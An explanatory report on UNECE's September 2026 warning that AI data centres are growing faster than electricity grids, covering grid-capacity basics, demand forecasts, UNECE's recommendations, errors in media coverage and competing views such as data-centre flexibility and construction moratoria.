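# The UNECE warning of September 2026 that AI data centres threaten electricity systems

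## UNECE, its September 2026 paper and the basics of grid capacity

On 8 September 2026 the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), a regional UN body based in Geneva, warned that data centres are growing faster than the electricity networks that supply them. A data centre is a building or campus full of computers that store data and run software for users elsewhere. The warning was mainly about those that companies are building for artificial intelligence (AI).

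UNECE issued the warning in a press release about a new expert paper. It wrote that an international Task Force on Digitalization in Energy had developed the paper to inform debates later that month at the Committee on Sustainable Energy, where member governments discuss energy policy. UN News ran the story the same day under the headline *AI datacentres pose growing threat to electricity systems worldwide*. The Spanish agency EFE also reported it that day from Geneva, and Paraguay's ABC Color published the EFE dispatch as *La ONU advierte de peligros derivados de la creciente demanda de electricidad* (2026).

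In its short release, UNECE set out the Task Force's main conclusions, its recommendations and a few figures, but no calculations. It did not give the paper's title or name its individual authors. The central problem is that developers can build a large site in two to five years, while new transmission lines often take more than ten.

### The commission and its energy bodies

The UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) set up UNECE in 1947 to help rebuild Europe after the war. It is one of five UN regional commissions, and its 56 member states now extend beyond Europe to include the United States, Canada, Israel, Turkey, Russia and the countries of Central Asia. The American membership matters for this subject because much of the world's data-centre capacity is outside Europe. According to IEA's *Overcoming energy constraints is key to delivering on Europe's data centre goals* (2025), Europe's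 share fell from more than 25% in 2015 to 15% in 2024 because the markets in the United States and China grew faster. China is not a member of UNECE.

The commission's powers are modest. Under the terms of reference that ECOSOC (2006) endorsed, it may commission studies, collect statistics and make recommendations directly to its member governments. Each member has one vote and a majority decides, but the commission may not take action on any country without that country's agreement. UN-Energy's *United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE)* explains that UNECE also negotiates conventions and standards, some of them legally binding. Those conventions bind the governments that choose to join them, whereas an expert paper on data centres is not binding.

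The Committee on Sustainable Energy, one of UNECE's sectoral committees, oversees the commission's energy programme. Its expert groups and task forces do most of the detailed work. ITU's *UN Executive Briefing on Unlocking the potential of virtual worlds* records that the Committee created the Task Force on Digitalization in Energy in 2020 and placed it under the Group of Experts on Energy Efficiency. The Task Force follows new digital technology, studies how it could serve the whole energy system and which policies hinder this, and organises meetings between researchers, industry and officials.

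Its members come from governments and from outside the UN. One co-chair, Elizabeth Massey, is a data director at The Energy Authority, an American company that trades power for public utilities, according to the Energy and Meteorology Portal. A researcher at the Technical University of Denmark (DTU) took part in a 2025 session as a Task Force member, according to DTU's *2025 UNECE Sustainable Energy Week* (2025).

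Until recently the Task Force mostly treated digital technology as a help to the grid. The papers that ITU lists cover big data, cyber-resilience and the habits that keep people from using digital energy tools. The trade portal eTrade for all described a UNECE collection of case studies, built on the Task Force's recommendations, that included a Canadian project using AI to forecast electricity demand. The September 2026 paper instead treats AI as a source of demand that itself needs to be forecast.

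The 2026 paper serves much the same purpose as a background document on resilient energy systems that the officers of the Committee's six subsidiary bodies wrote for its 2022 session. UNECE labelled that text an unofficial room document, meant to "facilitate the discussions", with technical recommendations that the Committee could consider. The Committee's 35th session opened in Geneva on 30 September and ran for two days, according to UNECE (2026). Delegates could adopt, amend or ignore the Task Force's advice, and even a recommendation that they adopted would leave each government to decide for itself.

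The paper is not binding on any government, grid operator or data-centre company. National and regional authorities have the power to refuse a connection, set a tariff or approve a new line. The paper can influence them only as far as they find its evidence and arguments convincing.

### Power, energy and the grid

Judging that evidence requires understanding a few basic ideas about electricity, starting with the difference between power and energy. Power is the rate at which something uses or produces electricity, and energy is the total used or produced over a period. A 2-kilowatt heater that runs for three hours uses 6 kilowatt-hours of energy. For whole countries, the usual units are the gigawatt (GW), which is a million kilowatts, and the terawatt-hour (TWh), which is a billion kilowatt-hours. A site that draws 1 GW continuously for a year (8,760 hours) uses 8.76 TWh.

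Forecasters usually give data-centre demand in TWh, because annual energy determines how much fuel power stations burn and roughly how large the bills are. Grid engineers worry more about power, measured in gigawatts, because a cable has to carry whatever its users draw at the busiest moment of the year, however little they draw at other times.

Generation and transmission are also separate. Power stations, wind farms and solar parks generate electricity. The transmission network of high-voltage lines and substations carries it over long distances, and lower-voltage distribution lines take it to homes and most businesses. A country can generate plenty of electricity and still be unable to deliver enough to a particular site.

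Grid capacity, the power that a network can deliver without breaching its safety limits, varies by location. Lines and transformers heat up as they carry more current, so each has a maximum load. Operators also keep some capacity in reserve in case equipment fails. Suppose that two lines, each able to carry 500 megawatts (MW, thousandths of a gigawatt), feed a district on the edge of a city. The operator can safely promise only about 500 MW there, not 1,000 MW, because if one line failed, the other would have to carry the whole flow. If existing customers already draw 450 MW on a winter evening, the district has room for only 50 MW more, even if power stations stand idle elsewhere in the country. A developer who wants to build a 200 MW data centre there must wait for a new line, accept restrictions or go somewhere else. Developers in that position join a connection queue, the list of projects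 waiting for permission and equipment to connect.

Supply must also match demand at every moment, since the wires store almost no energy. Batteries and pumped-water reservoirs can help, but they too have to release their energy at the right time. The frequency of an alternating-current grid reflects this balance, and operators hold it very close to 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America. When users draw more than generators supply, the large spinning machines in conventional power stations slow down and the frequency falls. A sudden drop in demand has the opposite effect. The energy stored in the spinning machines, called inertia, slows these changes and gives automatic controls a few seconds to respond.

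A large user can upset this balance by disconnecting from the grid as well as by drawing too much power from it. Faults on transmission lines, such as those caused by lightning strikes, briefly lower the voltage. Equipment without good ride-through, the ability to stay connected until the dip has passed, switches off. Idaho National Laboratory's *Digital Assurance for Large Load Growth* (2026) describes how voltage and frequency then move outside their acceptable range, other loads and generators disconnect to protect themselves, and the disturbance can spread.

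### How an AI data centre differs from an ordinary one

An ordinary data centre handles many unrelated jobs, such as email, web pages, company databases and video. Their busy and quiet periods tend to offset each other, so the site's total demand changes fairly smoothly over the day. An AI data centre consists mainly of specialised chips that train and run AI models. During training, thousands of these chips work in step on one calculation and can all pause at once to exchange results, so the site's power draw may rise or fall sharply within seconds. UNECE gave this variability as its reason for thinking that AI sites could disturb voltage and frequency, particularly on grids with a lot of renewable generation.

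The other difference is how much electricity AI uses. *From Gridlock to Grid Asset* (2025), by CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation, notes that AI applications are driving energy demand far beyond that of traditional computing, just as efficiency gains in chips and buildings are levelling off. For years those gains had offset much of the growth in computing. If they weaken while computing keeps growing, electricity use will rise more closely in line with it.

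Engineers class AI data centres and cryptocurrency mines as large loads, meaning single sites whose demand is big enough to affect the grid around them. There is no agreed definition of how large a site must be. *Integration of large power electronics interfaced loads in power systems* collects several definitions. Australia's rule-maker proposed a threshold of 30 MW in March 2026, while the operator in the Canadian province of Alberta counts data centres of any size that connect at 69 kilovolts or above. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, sets no number and goes by a site's effect on the network. These differences make counts of large loads from different countries hard to compare.

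### The headline figures in gigawatts

In the release, UNECE put the electricity consumption of the world's data centres at about 485 TWh in 2025 and projected 950 TWh by 2030. UN News credited both numbers to the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that publishes energy statistics and forecasts. The numbers cover data centres of every kind, so they include consumption unrelated to AI.

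Dividing the annual figures in TWh by 8.76 gives average power in GW. The 2025 figure comes to about 55 GW and the 2030 figure to about 108 GW. The increase of 53 GW equals the demand of 53 sites each drawing a gigawatt all year. Cryptocurrency mining, which UNECE counted separately at 100 to 130 TWh a year, adds 11 to 15 GW. The IEA has since published a slightly higher forecast. Its *World Energy Outlook 2026* puts data centres at roughly 1,000 TWh by 2030, or about 114 GW, according to *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026).

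These averages understate the capacity the grid has to provide. A grid operator normally has to reserve the full power that a site's connection agreement allows, though no site draws that much all the time. If data centres drew two-thirds of their reserved power on average, an average demand of 108 GW would require about 160 GW of connections.

Growth from 485 to 950 TWh in five years averages about 14% a year. Total electricity demand worldwide rose by only about 3% in 2025, according to Bocca (2026) of the World Economic Forum.

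UNECE also described data-centre consumption as "equivalent to 3% of global demand", in a sentence that covers both 2025 and 2030, but the share applies only to 2030. An earlier IEA estimate, which appears in the European Commission's *In focus* (2025), put data centres at 415 TWh, or about 1.5% of world consumption, which implies a world total of nearly 28,000 TWh. 485 TWh is about 1.7% of that total. If world demand keeps growing by 3% a year, it will reach about 33,000 TWh in 2030, and 950 TWh will be just under 3% of it. On the same assumption, data centres would account for around a tenth of the growth in electricity demand between 2025 and 2030, and the rest would come from other uses, including factories, vehicles, heating and air conditioning.

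A tenth of the growth would not threaten any grid if it were spread evenly. World electricity demand averages more than 3,200 GW, so another 53 GW, spread in proportion to existing demand, would add less than 2% over five years. Most operators could absorb that in their ordinary plans.

But UNECE called the growth of data centres "highly concentrated geographically" and wrote that they cluster where connections and regulation are favourable. A campus that draws a constant 1 GW would account for about 0.03% of world electricity demand. In a region whose demand averages 4 GW, the same campus would raise demand by a quarter. In the district with room for 50 MW, it would need twenty times the free capacity.

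Data centres are also getting larger, which makes the problem worse. Europe has more than 10,500 of them, and their computers can draw about 12.7 GW in total, according to REGlobal's *Europe's energy transformation*, a summary of an ENTSO-E report from May 2026. The average site therefore draws up to about 1.2 MW before cooling, a load that a local network can often take on without much rebuilding. Newer sites have demand comparable to that of heavy industry. A campus with 1 GW of computers would match more than 800 average European data centres, and all of its power would have to be delivered to one place.

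## UNECE's argument that data centres are outrunning the grid

A campus that needs a gigawatt in one place would cause little trouble if the network around it could grow as quickly as the campus. UNECE argues that in many regions it cannot, and that governments should therefore plan for data centres instead of dealing with each application as it arrives. The argument runs through several paragraphs of the release. Put in order, it has four premises and a conclusion:

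1. Developers can build a large load in two to five years, while a new transmission line often takes more than ten.
2. The new demand is large, clusters in a few places and is hard to forecast.
3. Grid operators know too little about how these sites use electricity.
4. Governments and regulators wrote the existing rules for demand that grew predictably.
5. Grid capacity will therefore stay short for years where data centres cluster, and authorities should decide deliberately how to share it out.

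According to UNECE, grid operators often face slow construction, unpredictable demand, inadequate data and unsuitable rules at the same time. The combination makes the argument stronger than any one of these problems would alone. Operators could manage slow construction if planners could foresee demand ten years ahead, and they could respond to unexpected demand if a line took two years to build. Good data and suitable rules would help them get by with the lines they have.

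### Slow lines and fast buildings

If a campus takes three years to build and a new power line takes ten, and work on both starts in 2026, the campus will be ready in 2029 and the line in 2036. For the seven years in between, the campus can use only the spare capacity on existing lines. To have the line ready by 2029, the grid operator would have had to start in 2019, three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

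Waiting times in Europe are similar. *Easing Data Centre Integration in Europe* (2026), a slide deck from the German think tank Agora Energiewende, puts the longest connection queues at seven to ten years. It also cites the European Commission's aim of tripling Europe's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, which a project that waits ten years for a connection cannot contribute to.

UNECE attributed the slow expansion of transmission to planning and permitting, so the grid is lagging partly because of laws that governments can change. But UNECE also mentioned a physical limit, the supply of grid equipment. In the United States, large loads will probably raise demand for this equipment and put pressure on suppliers by 2030.

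UNECE wrote that lines "often" take more than a decade to complete and that demand is outpacing infrastructure "in many regions", so its argument allows for exceptions. A data centre next to a substation with spare capacity may need only a short cable. The difference in construction times between data centres and lines causes a shortage only where existing lines are nearly full.

### Demand that is hard to foresee

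Recent data support UNECE's projection of demand for 2030, which requires growth of only about 14% a year. Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and consumption at AI-focused sites rose even faster, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

UNECE also cited a forecast that global capital spending on data centres will rise from roughly $800 billion a year in 2026 to $1.8 trillion in 2050. The 2026 figure is plausible, since the IEA put capital spending by just five large technology companies at more than $400 billion in 2025 and expected it to rise a further 75% in 2026, which would take it above $700 billion. The 2050 figure is much weaker evidence, because UNECE did not name the forecaster and nobody can predict much about computing 24 years ahead. If the forecast is roughly right, though, the building boom will continue past 2030, and customers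 will still be waiting for a power line that opens in 2036.

The concentration of data centres is the better-established half of the premise. *The Energy and AI Nexus* (Singh, 2026), a presentation from the IEA's economics office, also describes clustering as a difficulty for local grids, and REGlobal reports that European sites are becoming fewer and more concentrated.

REGlobal forecasts that European data centres will use 199 to 254 TWh of electricity in 2035, depending on the scenario. The 55 TWh difference equals about 6.3 GW running all year, or more than six one-gigawatt campuses. Even with a correct total, planners would not know which towns those campuses will be near. If a grid operator builds for the low figure and demand is higher, the queue for connections grows, but if it builds for the high figure and demand only reaches the low one, somebody has to pay for idle lines for decades.

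UNECE also calls demand "largely uncertain", which is somewhat at odds with its claim that demand is outrunning the grid. Some of the demand may never appear, and the shortage may be smaller than it looks. The best defence of UNECE's position is that better data and conditional grid connections cost far less than a new power line and are useful even if some of the demand never arrives, so governments can adopt them before the forecast is settled.

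### What operators do not know

UNECE said it was a "key operational risk" that operators have a limited view of how large loads behave. According to UN News, regulators do not have enough real-time information about how large sites use electricity to anticipate their effect on the grid.

The danger in daily operation is that a data centre's demand can change without warning. Meters record what a site has drawn, but the control room cannot use them to predict that a training run will pause in ten seconds or that the site's equipment will switch to backup power at the next voltage dip. An operator that does not know how a site will react has to keep more capacity in reserve.

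Missing information can also tie up grid capacity at the planning stage. Suppose that a data centre has an agreement for 200 MW but never draws more than 130 MW. The grid operator has to keep the other 70 MW free in case the company installs more chips next year. If the company shared its plans, that could ease the shortage without any new lines, but only if it also accepted a lower limit so that another customer could use the spare capacity.

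ENTSO-E's *From energy demand to grid support* (2026) announced a report by Europe's transmission operators on how data centres consume electricity, what that means for secure operation and how connection requirements are changing. The operators' interest suggests that UNECE has identified a real operational concern, though it is not evidence of how much any particular operator already knows.

### Rules for a slower kind of growth

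Many operators have traditionally handled applications first come, first served. This works well enough when most applicants are housing estates and ordinary businesses, whose needs change slowly and are small relative to the network's capacity. But when one applicant wants as much power as a city, or developers apply in several places and intend to build in only one, an early, doubtful project can hold capacity that a later, more certain one needs.

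BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), a study by an energy research firm, surveys what authorities are trying in place of the older rules. Some authorities set minimum requirements for project maturity. Others make developers commit money to move forward in the queue, or study applications in groups. These changes support UNECE's view that the older rules fit poorly. They also support its description of regulation as evolving but incomplete, because authorities have begun to act, though in different ways.

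New rules are slow to take effect. In a position paper, ENTSO-E (2025) pointed out that grid users usually sign connection agreements a few years before completing their projects, and that countries then need time to implement new technical requirements. A data centre that signs in 2026 may open in 2029 with equipment that meets only the 2026 rules.

In the European Union, for example, the European Commission had still not formally adopted new connection codes by January 2026, according to Uptime Institute's *EU power providers urged to protect grids from data centers* (2026). ENTSO-E advised transmission operators to apply the codes anyway and to add minimum requirements for data centres, because it saw a risk that the way these sites operate could cause blackouts.

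### From a mismatch to scarcity

If UNECE's premises hold, grid capacity in popular locations is scarce, and somebody has to decide who gets it. UNECE did not put it this way in its release, where it described only electricity as "scarce" and warned that countries could use it for AI whose value others capture abroad. BloombergNEF comes closer when it describes competitive processes as a way to "allocate scarce capacity to strategically important projects".

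A country that is short of electricity needs more generation or less consumption, while one that is short of grid capacity needs new lines or better use of existing ones. UNECE noted that Ireland links data-centre connections to new generating capacity. A new power station adds electricity wherever it is built, but it relieves an overloaded line only if it is on the data centre's side of the bottleneck.

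Scarce grid capacity is not enough reason for authorities to choose between projects. A queue already allocates capacity by date of application, and an auction could allocate it by price. UNECE assumes that public bodies can do better than either by weighing what each project offers the grid and the wider economy when it calls for a move from "reactive power connection decisions to strategic integration". Critics could accept all the figures in the release and still doubt that officials can pick the right projects.

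Some countries no longer rely on a simple queue for grid connections. Finland has removed automatic priority for data centres of 10 MW or more unless they generate power locally, according to Udinmwen's *Finland strips big data centers of automatic grid priority* (2026). Norway's transmission operator, Statnett, has paused new capacity reservations for data centres until August 2027 at the latest, according to Enerdata's *Statnett pauses new grid capacity for data centres in Norway* (2026).

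### How the risks follow

UNECE's main concerns are reliability and resilience. Reliability is the ability to supply customers through ordinary peaks and equipment failures. It suffers when new demand uses up the spare capacity on existing lines before new lines open. If an operator lets demand exceed the safe limit, it may have to cut off some customers when a line fails. Keeping demand within the limit avoids this risk but makes new customers wait longer for a connection.

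Resilience is the ability to withstand a severe disturbance and recover from it. It depends more on how data centres behave than on construction times. UNECE warned that rapid swings in AI demand could, in extreme cases, lead to cascading failures. More transmission might reduce this danger, but a data centre can disconnect suddenly even from a strong grid. The risk comes mainly from operators' lack of information and from connection rules that do not yet require suitable behaviour from data centres.

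The regulatory risk affects investors as well as the grid. Developers cannot easily compare sites or order the right equipment if they do not know what conditions a country will impose, or when. UNECE complained that authorities apply conditional connections inconsistently and without common standards. For example, there is no agreed definition of a large load, so a site may face special requirements in one country and none in another.

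Infrastructure costs are a problem because the grid operator has to commit money to a line years before anyone knows whether the data centre will use it fully. If the project shrinks or fails, other customers may pay for the line, which is a cross-subsidy. If the operator waits until demand is certain, it delays the development. UNECE identified both risks, and also that badly designed rules could lead to investment in the wrong places.

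The environmental footprint fits the mismatch least well, because a data centre needs land, materials and often water even where the grid has spare capacity. Grid delays do explain one part of the footprint, as BloombergNEF found that developers who face long waits are planning their own gas-fired power plants. Otherwise, the environmental and grid problems are linked mostly because clustering, poor disclosure and divided responsibility make both worse.

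### The recommendations and the roadmap

UNECE's most concrete recommendations concern information. It called for greater data transparency, standardised reporting and real-time information exchange between data centre and grid operators. Grid operators could use such data to plan lines and prepare for sudden changes in demand. UNECE did not specify in the release which measurements companies should share, how often, or how authorities would protect commercial secrets. It also wanted developers, system operators, regulators and local authorities to coordinate with the agencies responsible for water, land and infrastructure.

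UNECE was more cautious about conditional connections. It described a move towards them and criticised how unevenly countries apply them, which implies support for common standards, but it did not recommend any particular condition. It also wrote that data centres could shift or reduce their demand, store energy, generate power on site and supply waste heat, but seldom do so because economic incentives favour continuous operation. A connection agreement could change those incentives by offering an earlier connection in return for flexibility.

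UNECE wanted siting decisions to take account of water, land, environmental effects, digital connectivity and local economic development as well as the grid. These criteria will sometimes conflict. A region with spare transmission capacity may be short of water or have poor fibre links, and UNECE did not say in the release how to weigh such factors. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, addresses the grid more specifically in *Wired for power* (2026), which recommends hosting-capacity maps that show developers where the network can take more demand. Enlit, an energy trade outlet, likewise argues that open information on hosting capacity could steer developers to regions with spare capacity.

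UNECE asked governments to set clear rules that divide costs and risks fairly among developers, infrastructure providers and consumers. It proposed environmental reporting over the whole life of a facility, covering energy, carbon, water, land, materials and electronic waste. It also said authorities should consider the combined effect of several facilities in the same area, which site-by-site assessments can miss.

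More broadly, UNECE wanted governments to treat energy planning, economic development, digital policy, environmental management, spatial planning and national security as parts of a single strategy. A joint assessment could prevent an energy ministry from approving a site that the water authority cannot supply. If it were added to the separate assessments instead of replacing them, though, it could further slow a system whose slowness was the original complaint.

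The Task Force concluded that authorities should follow a phased roadmap, which UNECE summarised as "immediate risk management with longer-term planning reform". In its release, UNECE did not list the phases, give dates or say which body should act first. Reporting requirements and minimum technical standards seem like early steps, because an operator can introduce them without waiting for a new power line. Reforms of siting, cost allocation and national planning would take longer. This order is inferred from the measures, and the Task Force may have arranged them differently.

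UNECE blamed slow transmission on planning and permitting, but its published recommendations mostly concern how governments should manage the loads and largely leave out faster construction. "Planning reform" may include quicker permits, but UNECE did not say so. The OECD puts more weight on supply. Alongside connection queues with explicit criteria and flexible access, it recommends anticipatory investment, in which operators build before firm demand arrives, with clear rules on how they recover the cost. If governments could shorten the ten years it takes to build transmission, they would have less need to ration capacity.

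### Which parts evidence can settle

Most of the premises can be tested against records. Grid operators know when developers applied, when construction ended and when the power came on, so they can compare how long data centres and power lines take to build. They can also measure how much demand clusters and check old forecasts against what happened. An audit could show what data each operator receives. Engineers can test the claims about voltage and frequency with simulations and recordings of real disturbances.

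Whether the rules are out of date is partly a question of fact. A researcher can establish what a connection code requires and whether it covers how an AI data centre behaves. Whether the code is adequate also depends on how much risk of a blackout a society will accept and how much it will pay to reduce that risk.

Judgements about fairness, digital sovereignty and public value depend on values as well as evidence. Economists can estimate how much of a data centre's profit leaves the country and how much the centre adds to household bills. But they cannot determine from those numbers alone how much a government should pay for domestic computing capacity, or whether a hospital's new wing, a battery factory and an AI campus deserve equal places in the queue for grid connections. Evidence can support or refute UNECE's warning that cheap energy "alone does not ensure durable economic benefits".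 To follow its recommendation to align data centres with the public interest, governments must also decide what that interest is.

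## How the warning was received and which views compete with it

News outlets on four continents carried UNECE's warning, most of them within a week. Nearly everything they printed about the grid came from the release or from UN News's version of it. UN News had changed the meaning of two of UNECE's points, and the German news agency dpa repeated both changes.

### What the coverage added and changed

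The Spanish-language coverage stayed closest to the release. EFE, in a dispatch published by ABC Color, wrote that the growth of AI data centres "puede amenazar" (can threaten) the resilience of electricity networks, and also mentioned water and land use. Rusca (2026), in *Los centros de datos amenazan la resiliencia eléctrica, advierte la UNECE*, followed the release almost paragraph by paragraph for El Clarín de Chile. Rusca kept UNECE's cautious wording on blackouts, writing that swings in demand "podrían provocar" (could cause) cascading failures. The article also included UNECE's concerns about digital sovereignty and cost.

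The American legal news service JURIST added the most new material, though little of it concerned the grid. *AI data centers pose growing threat to electricity systems worldwide, UNECE says* reported complaints about noise, air pollution and the burden on poor communities. It also cited researcher Shaolei Ren's estimate that training GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, could use about 700,000 litres of fresh water. On electricity, JURIST listed three proposals from the IEA: plan data-centre projects together with power investment, make electricity systems more flexible, and remove obstacles to using AI in the energy sector. It wrongly gave data centres 3% of the world's "energy" demand in 2030, when UNECE's figure was for electricity. Electricity is only about a fifth of final energy consumption, so the correct share of energy would be nearer 0.6%.

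The Tamil-language daily Theekkathir made a larger error with the same numbers. On 10 September 2026 it reported that data centres use 485 terawatts, but UNECE's figure was 485 terawatt-hours a year. 485 terawatts would be about 150 times the world's average electricity demand.

dpa mostly reproduced UN News. Its report in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, *UN: AI data centres pose growing threat to electricity systems*, drops the passages on who pays and on gaps in regulation but otherwise changes little. Its financial service, dpa-AFX, used the same opening in *AI Datacenters Pose Growing Threat To Electricity Systems Worldwide* (2026), which a German investors' website carried.

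These English-language reports from UN News, dpa and JURIST did not quote anyone who runs a grid or a data centre. They described the threat from data centres but left out UNECE's view that data centres could also help the grid by shifting their demand or storing energy, and that this potential is wasted under existing incentives.

### From "can lead to" to "already happening"

In the release, UNECE wrote that on grids with a lot of renewable generation, rapid swings in AI demand can in extreme cases "lead to voltage oscillations, unintended disconnections, and cascading failures". UN News listed the same three dangers but presented them as current rather than possible, adding, "This is already happening in some extreme cases".

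UN News named no grid, date or incident. It may have based the statement on the paper itself or on conversations with UNECE's staff, but the release does not support it. The wording is also too vague to check, because the three dangers differ so much in severity. An oscillation that engineers notice on one line and correct is much less serious than a cascading failure that blacks out a region. Engineering records are needed to establish whether AI data centres have caused any of the three.

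UN News also attributed to UNECE the view that grids relying on renewable energy "cannot adjust in real time". UNECE made the narrower claim that AI data centres can disproportionately affect voltage and frequency in such systems. Batteries and other fast equipment can respond to a sudden swing even where inertia is low.

UN News made a similar slip with the word "mismatch". UNECE used it to mean that data centres are built faster than the grid expands, but UN News wrote of a "mismatch between demand and supply" that had led countries to take "energy-saving measures". Its examples were Ireland's limits on new connections in Dublin and Dutch limits on where data centres can go. These limits keep new demand off a crowded network but do not reduce energy use at existing sites.

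### Where the spending forecast comes from

UN News's other major change concerned investment. It reported that data-centre consumption would almost double by 2030, and that investment in data-centre infrastructure would "on the other hand" double "only by 2050". The contrast suggests that the world is investing too slowly to keep up with demand.

UNECE gave no source for its spending figures, $800 billion a year in 2026 and $1.8 trillion in 2050, and did not include that contrast. The same years and amounts appear in nearly identical sentences in PwC's *Global investment in AI infrastructure to hit US$31.6 trillion through 2050* (2026), a press release that the accounting and consulting firm issued six days before UNECE's. UNECE almost certainly took its figures from there. PwC had commissioned the forecasting firm Oxford Economics to model spending in 46 countries and territories.

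The forecast covers what companies spend on data-centre buildings and the technology inside them, but not spending on the transmission network. Data-centre spending creates electricity demand, so faster growth in it would put more strain on grids, and UN News had the contrast backwards.

The comparison would be misleading even without that mistake, because a year's electricity consumption comes from every data centre in operation, while that year's capital spending pays only for new sites and replacement equipment. If companies spent $800 billion every year, consumption would still rise as long as some of the money went on additional sites.

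Most of the spending in PwC's forecast is on equipment that wears out or becomes outdated. According to PwC's *Data centre outlook*, servers, chips and other computing equipment will rise from 70% of total spending in 2026 to 93% in 2050, because companies replace chips and servers every four to six years. On these figures, annual spending on buildings and site infrastructure could fall by almost half, from about $240 billion in 2026 to about $126 billion in 2050, while total annual spending more than doubled. The forecast is therefore weak evidence that demand for new grid connections will keep growing until 2050.

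Other forecasters expect spending to grow much faster. The research firm Dell'Oro projected annual spending of $1.7 trillion by 2030, according to the technology site DIGIT, compared with PwC's $1.1 trillion for the same year. Dell'Oro later raised its 2026 estimate to more than $1 trillion, the trade outlet Converge Digest reported in *Dell'Oro: AI Infrastructure Spending Pushes 2026 Data Center Capex Above $1 Trillion*. Part of that increase reflects higher memory chip prices, which raise spending without adding to electricity demand.

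PwC does support UNECE on one point. It regards power as the main constraint on data centre construction and thinks its forecast will hold only if electricity reaches the sites quickly enough. Its central scenario for Europe already assumes that electricity supply limits construction, so the European figures understate what companies would build if the grid had enough capacity.

### What the Committee did

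The Group of Experts on Energy Efficiency met in Geneva on the two days before the Committee's session, according to UNECE. There is no known public record of what the Committee did with the paper, or of any reply to UNECE from a government, grid operator or company.

The wider debate about data centres and electricity began long before the release, and three positions in it compete with at least parts of UNECE's argument. None of the statements below is a reply to UNECE, and several are older than its warning.

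### Data centres as support for the grid

Some grid operators, think tanks and industry bodies hold that a data centre can make a grid more stable if rules and prices reward it for doing so. Their best argument is that data centres already own much of the equipment needed. Enlit, summarising a report by ENTSO-E, lists power electronics, batteries, cooling systems and computing work that operators can control. The batteries are meant to keep the site running during a power cut, but they could also supply some of its power when the grid is short of electricity. Cooling can often be paused briefly without overheating the computers. Operators can also delay a training run by an hour and move some jobs to another site.

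ENTSO-E goes further and argues that the controls a data centre needs to operate safely are also the basis for actively supporting the grid. If so, a regulator who requires safe operation has already secured much of what grid support requires, and the remaining cost may be small. According to the foreword of its *Data centres and the power system* (2026), ENTSO-E represents 40 transmission operators in 36 countries, who are responsible for keeping Europe's electricity system secure. This gives the argument some weight, because the operators have little reason to play down a danger they would have to deal with themselves.

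Flexible operation could reduce data centres' contribution to Europe's peak demand by up to 45% in 2035 and avoid 4 GW of fossil-fuelled backup, according to Agora Energiewende's *How data centre flexibility can help solve Europe's grid bottleneck* (2026), which presents a study with the consultancy Deloitte. Lower peaks would let more users share the same lines. But a 200 MW data centre that cut its peak demand by 45% would still draw 110 MW, too much for a district with only 50 MW to spare. Agora wants the EU to harmonise connection procedures and provide strong price signals, and does not expect companies to operate this way without them.

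The companies' own proposals focus more on getting connected. Enlit describes an industry agreement whose signatories want faster connections through "voluntary, predictable flexible connection frameworks" and reforms that move mature projects up the queue. In return, data centres would use non-fossil sources to help stabilise the grid in response to market signals. The European Data Centre Association (EUDCA) wants a plan to attract public and private investment in the grid. It also believes that energy should flow across the EU "unhindered by national restrictions on allocation", which is hard to reconcile with governments rationing power to data centres.

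UNECE agrees with much of this, including the complaint about incentives. The disagreement is mainly over compulsion, which also divides supporters of flexibility. ENTSO-E has asked for minimum technical requirements, while the signatories emphasise voluntary terms for flexible connections. Few data centre owners may accept voluntary terms, because they have to replace expensive chips every few years and lose money whenever the chips stand idle. A discount on electricity may not cover that loss.

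### Doubts about the size of the problem

Other analysts doubt that the demand is as large as the headlines suggest. They argue in part that data centres use a small share of the world's electricity. The Bank of Italy economists Ferriani and Gazzani, in *Powering the digital economy*, describe data centres' consumption as "relatively limited at the global level". EUDCA puts it at around 2–4% of the total in China, the United States and the EU. At that size, data centres add modestly to what factories, homes and transport already use, and national planners have coped with larger changes.

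But this objection is stronger against UN News's headline about electricity systems "worldwide" than against UNECE's argument, which depends on data centres clustering in a few places. EUDCA also gives estimates of more than 20% for Ireland, and Ferriani and Gazzani point to notable effects on electricity in some areas.

The argument that forecasts are inflated is a more serious objection to UNECE's case. S&P Global's *2026 Trends in Data Center Services & Infrastructure* expects the need for data centres to continue but warns that some current building plans may be delayed or never materialise. Totals based on applications count some projects more than once, and even a real project can stall for lack of chips, money or customers.

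In PwC's scenarios, if businesses adopt AI more slowly than the firm expects, spending through 2050 is about $10 trillion lower and some very large data centres stand half empty. Those sites might still hold connection agreements for their full power, which would add to the risk of idle lines and cross-subsidies.

None of these analysts predicts that demand will stop growing, and recent forecasts have tended to rise. Dell'Oro has raised its figure for 2026 spending. *Data centre energy consumption could double by 2030 straining grids, IEA warns* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the IEA repeated its warning in November that consumption could double by 2030 and strain grids. The doubts are strongest about individual projects and distant years, and planners need to know about both before they build a power line.

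### Slowing or stopping construction

Some local authorities have already stopped accepting new projects, at least temporarily. Dublin and Amsterdam had to pause them because the grid lacked capacity, according to the IEA. In the United States, the board of Loudoun County in Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters of data centres, voted to pause new applications, the trade outlet DCD reported on 18 September 2026.

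European campaigners want the same measure across the continent. Beyond Fossil Fuels' *Data centres and AI at COP31* (2026) announced that communities in many countries would protest on 6 and 7 November and call for an immediate moratorium on large data centres in Europe. Tech Policy Press' *The case for a temporary moratorium on large data centers in Europe* and Green Web Foundation's *The case for a moratorium on large data centers in Europe* argue that the European Commission has not shown why Europe needs to triple its data-centre capacity, how companies use the existing capacity, or how this growth fits with the EU's climate commitments. The campaigners also contend that many existing sites are underused and that new ones would mainly serve large corporate cloud providers, most of them American.

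The case for a pause rests on the burden of proof. Once a company has built a campus and a grid operator has reserved power for it, the approval is very hard to undo. A pause of a year or two is short compared with the ten years a new line may take, and authorities could use it to collect the information UNECE says they lack. Someone who accepts UNECE's account of how little operators know could reasonably conclude that authorities should find out more before approving more data centres.

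The obvious objection to a pause is that companies will build elsewhere. PwC already sees the Nordic countries becoming alternatives to Europe's crowded hubs. A pause may do some good if it sends projects to a region with spare grid capacity, but it can also send them to one whose grid is no better prepared. Norway has itself paused new reservations, which suggests that the Nordic countries have limits too. A moratorium across Europe would stop companies from moving projects within the continent, but it would send more of the computing, and any income it brings, to other continents.

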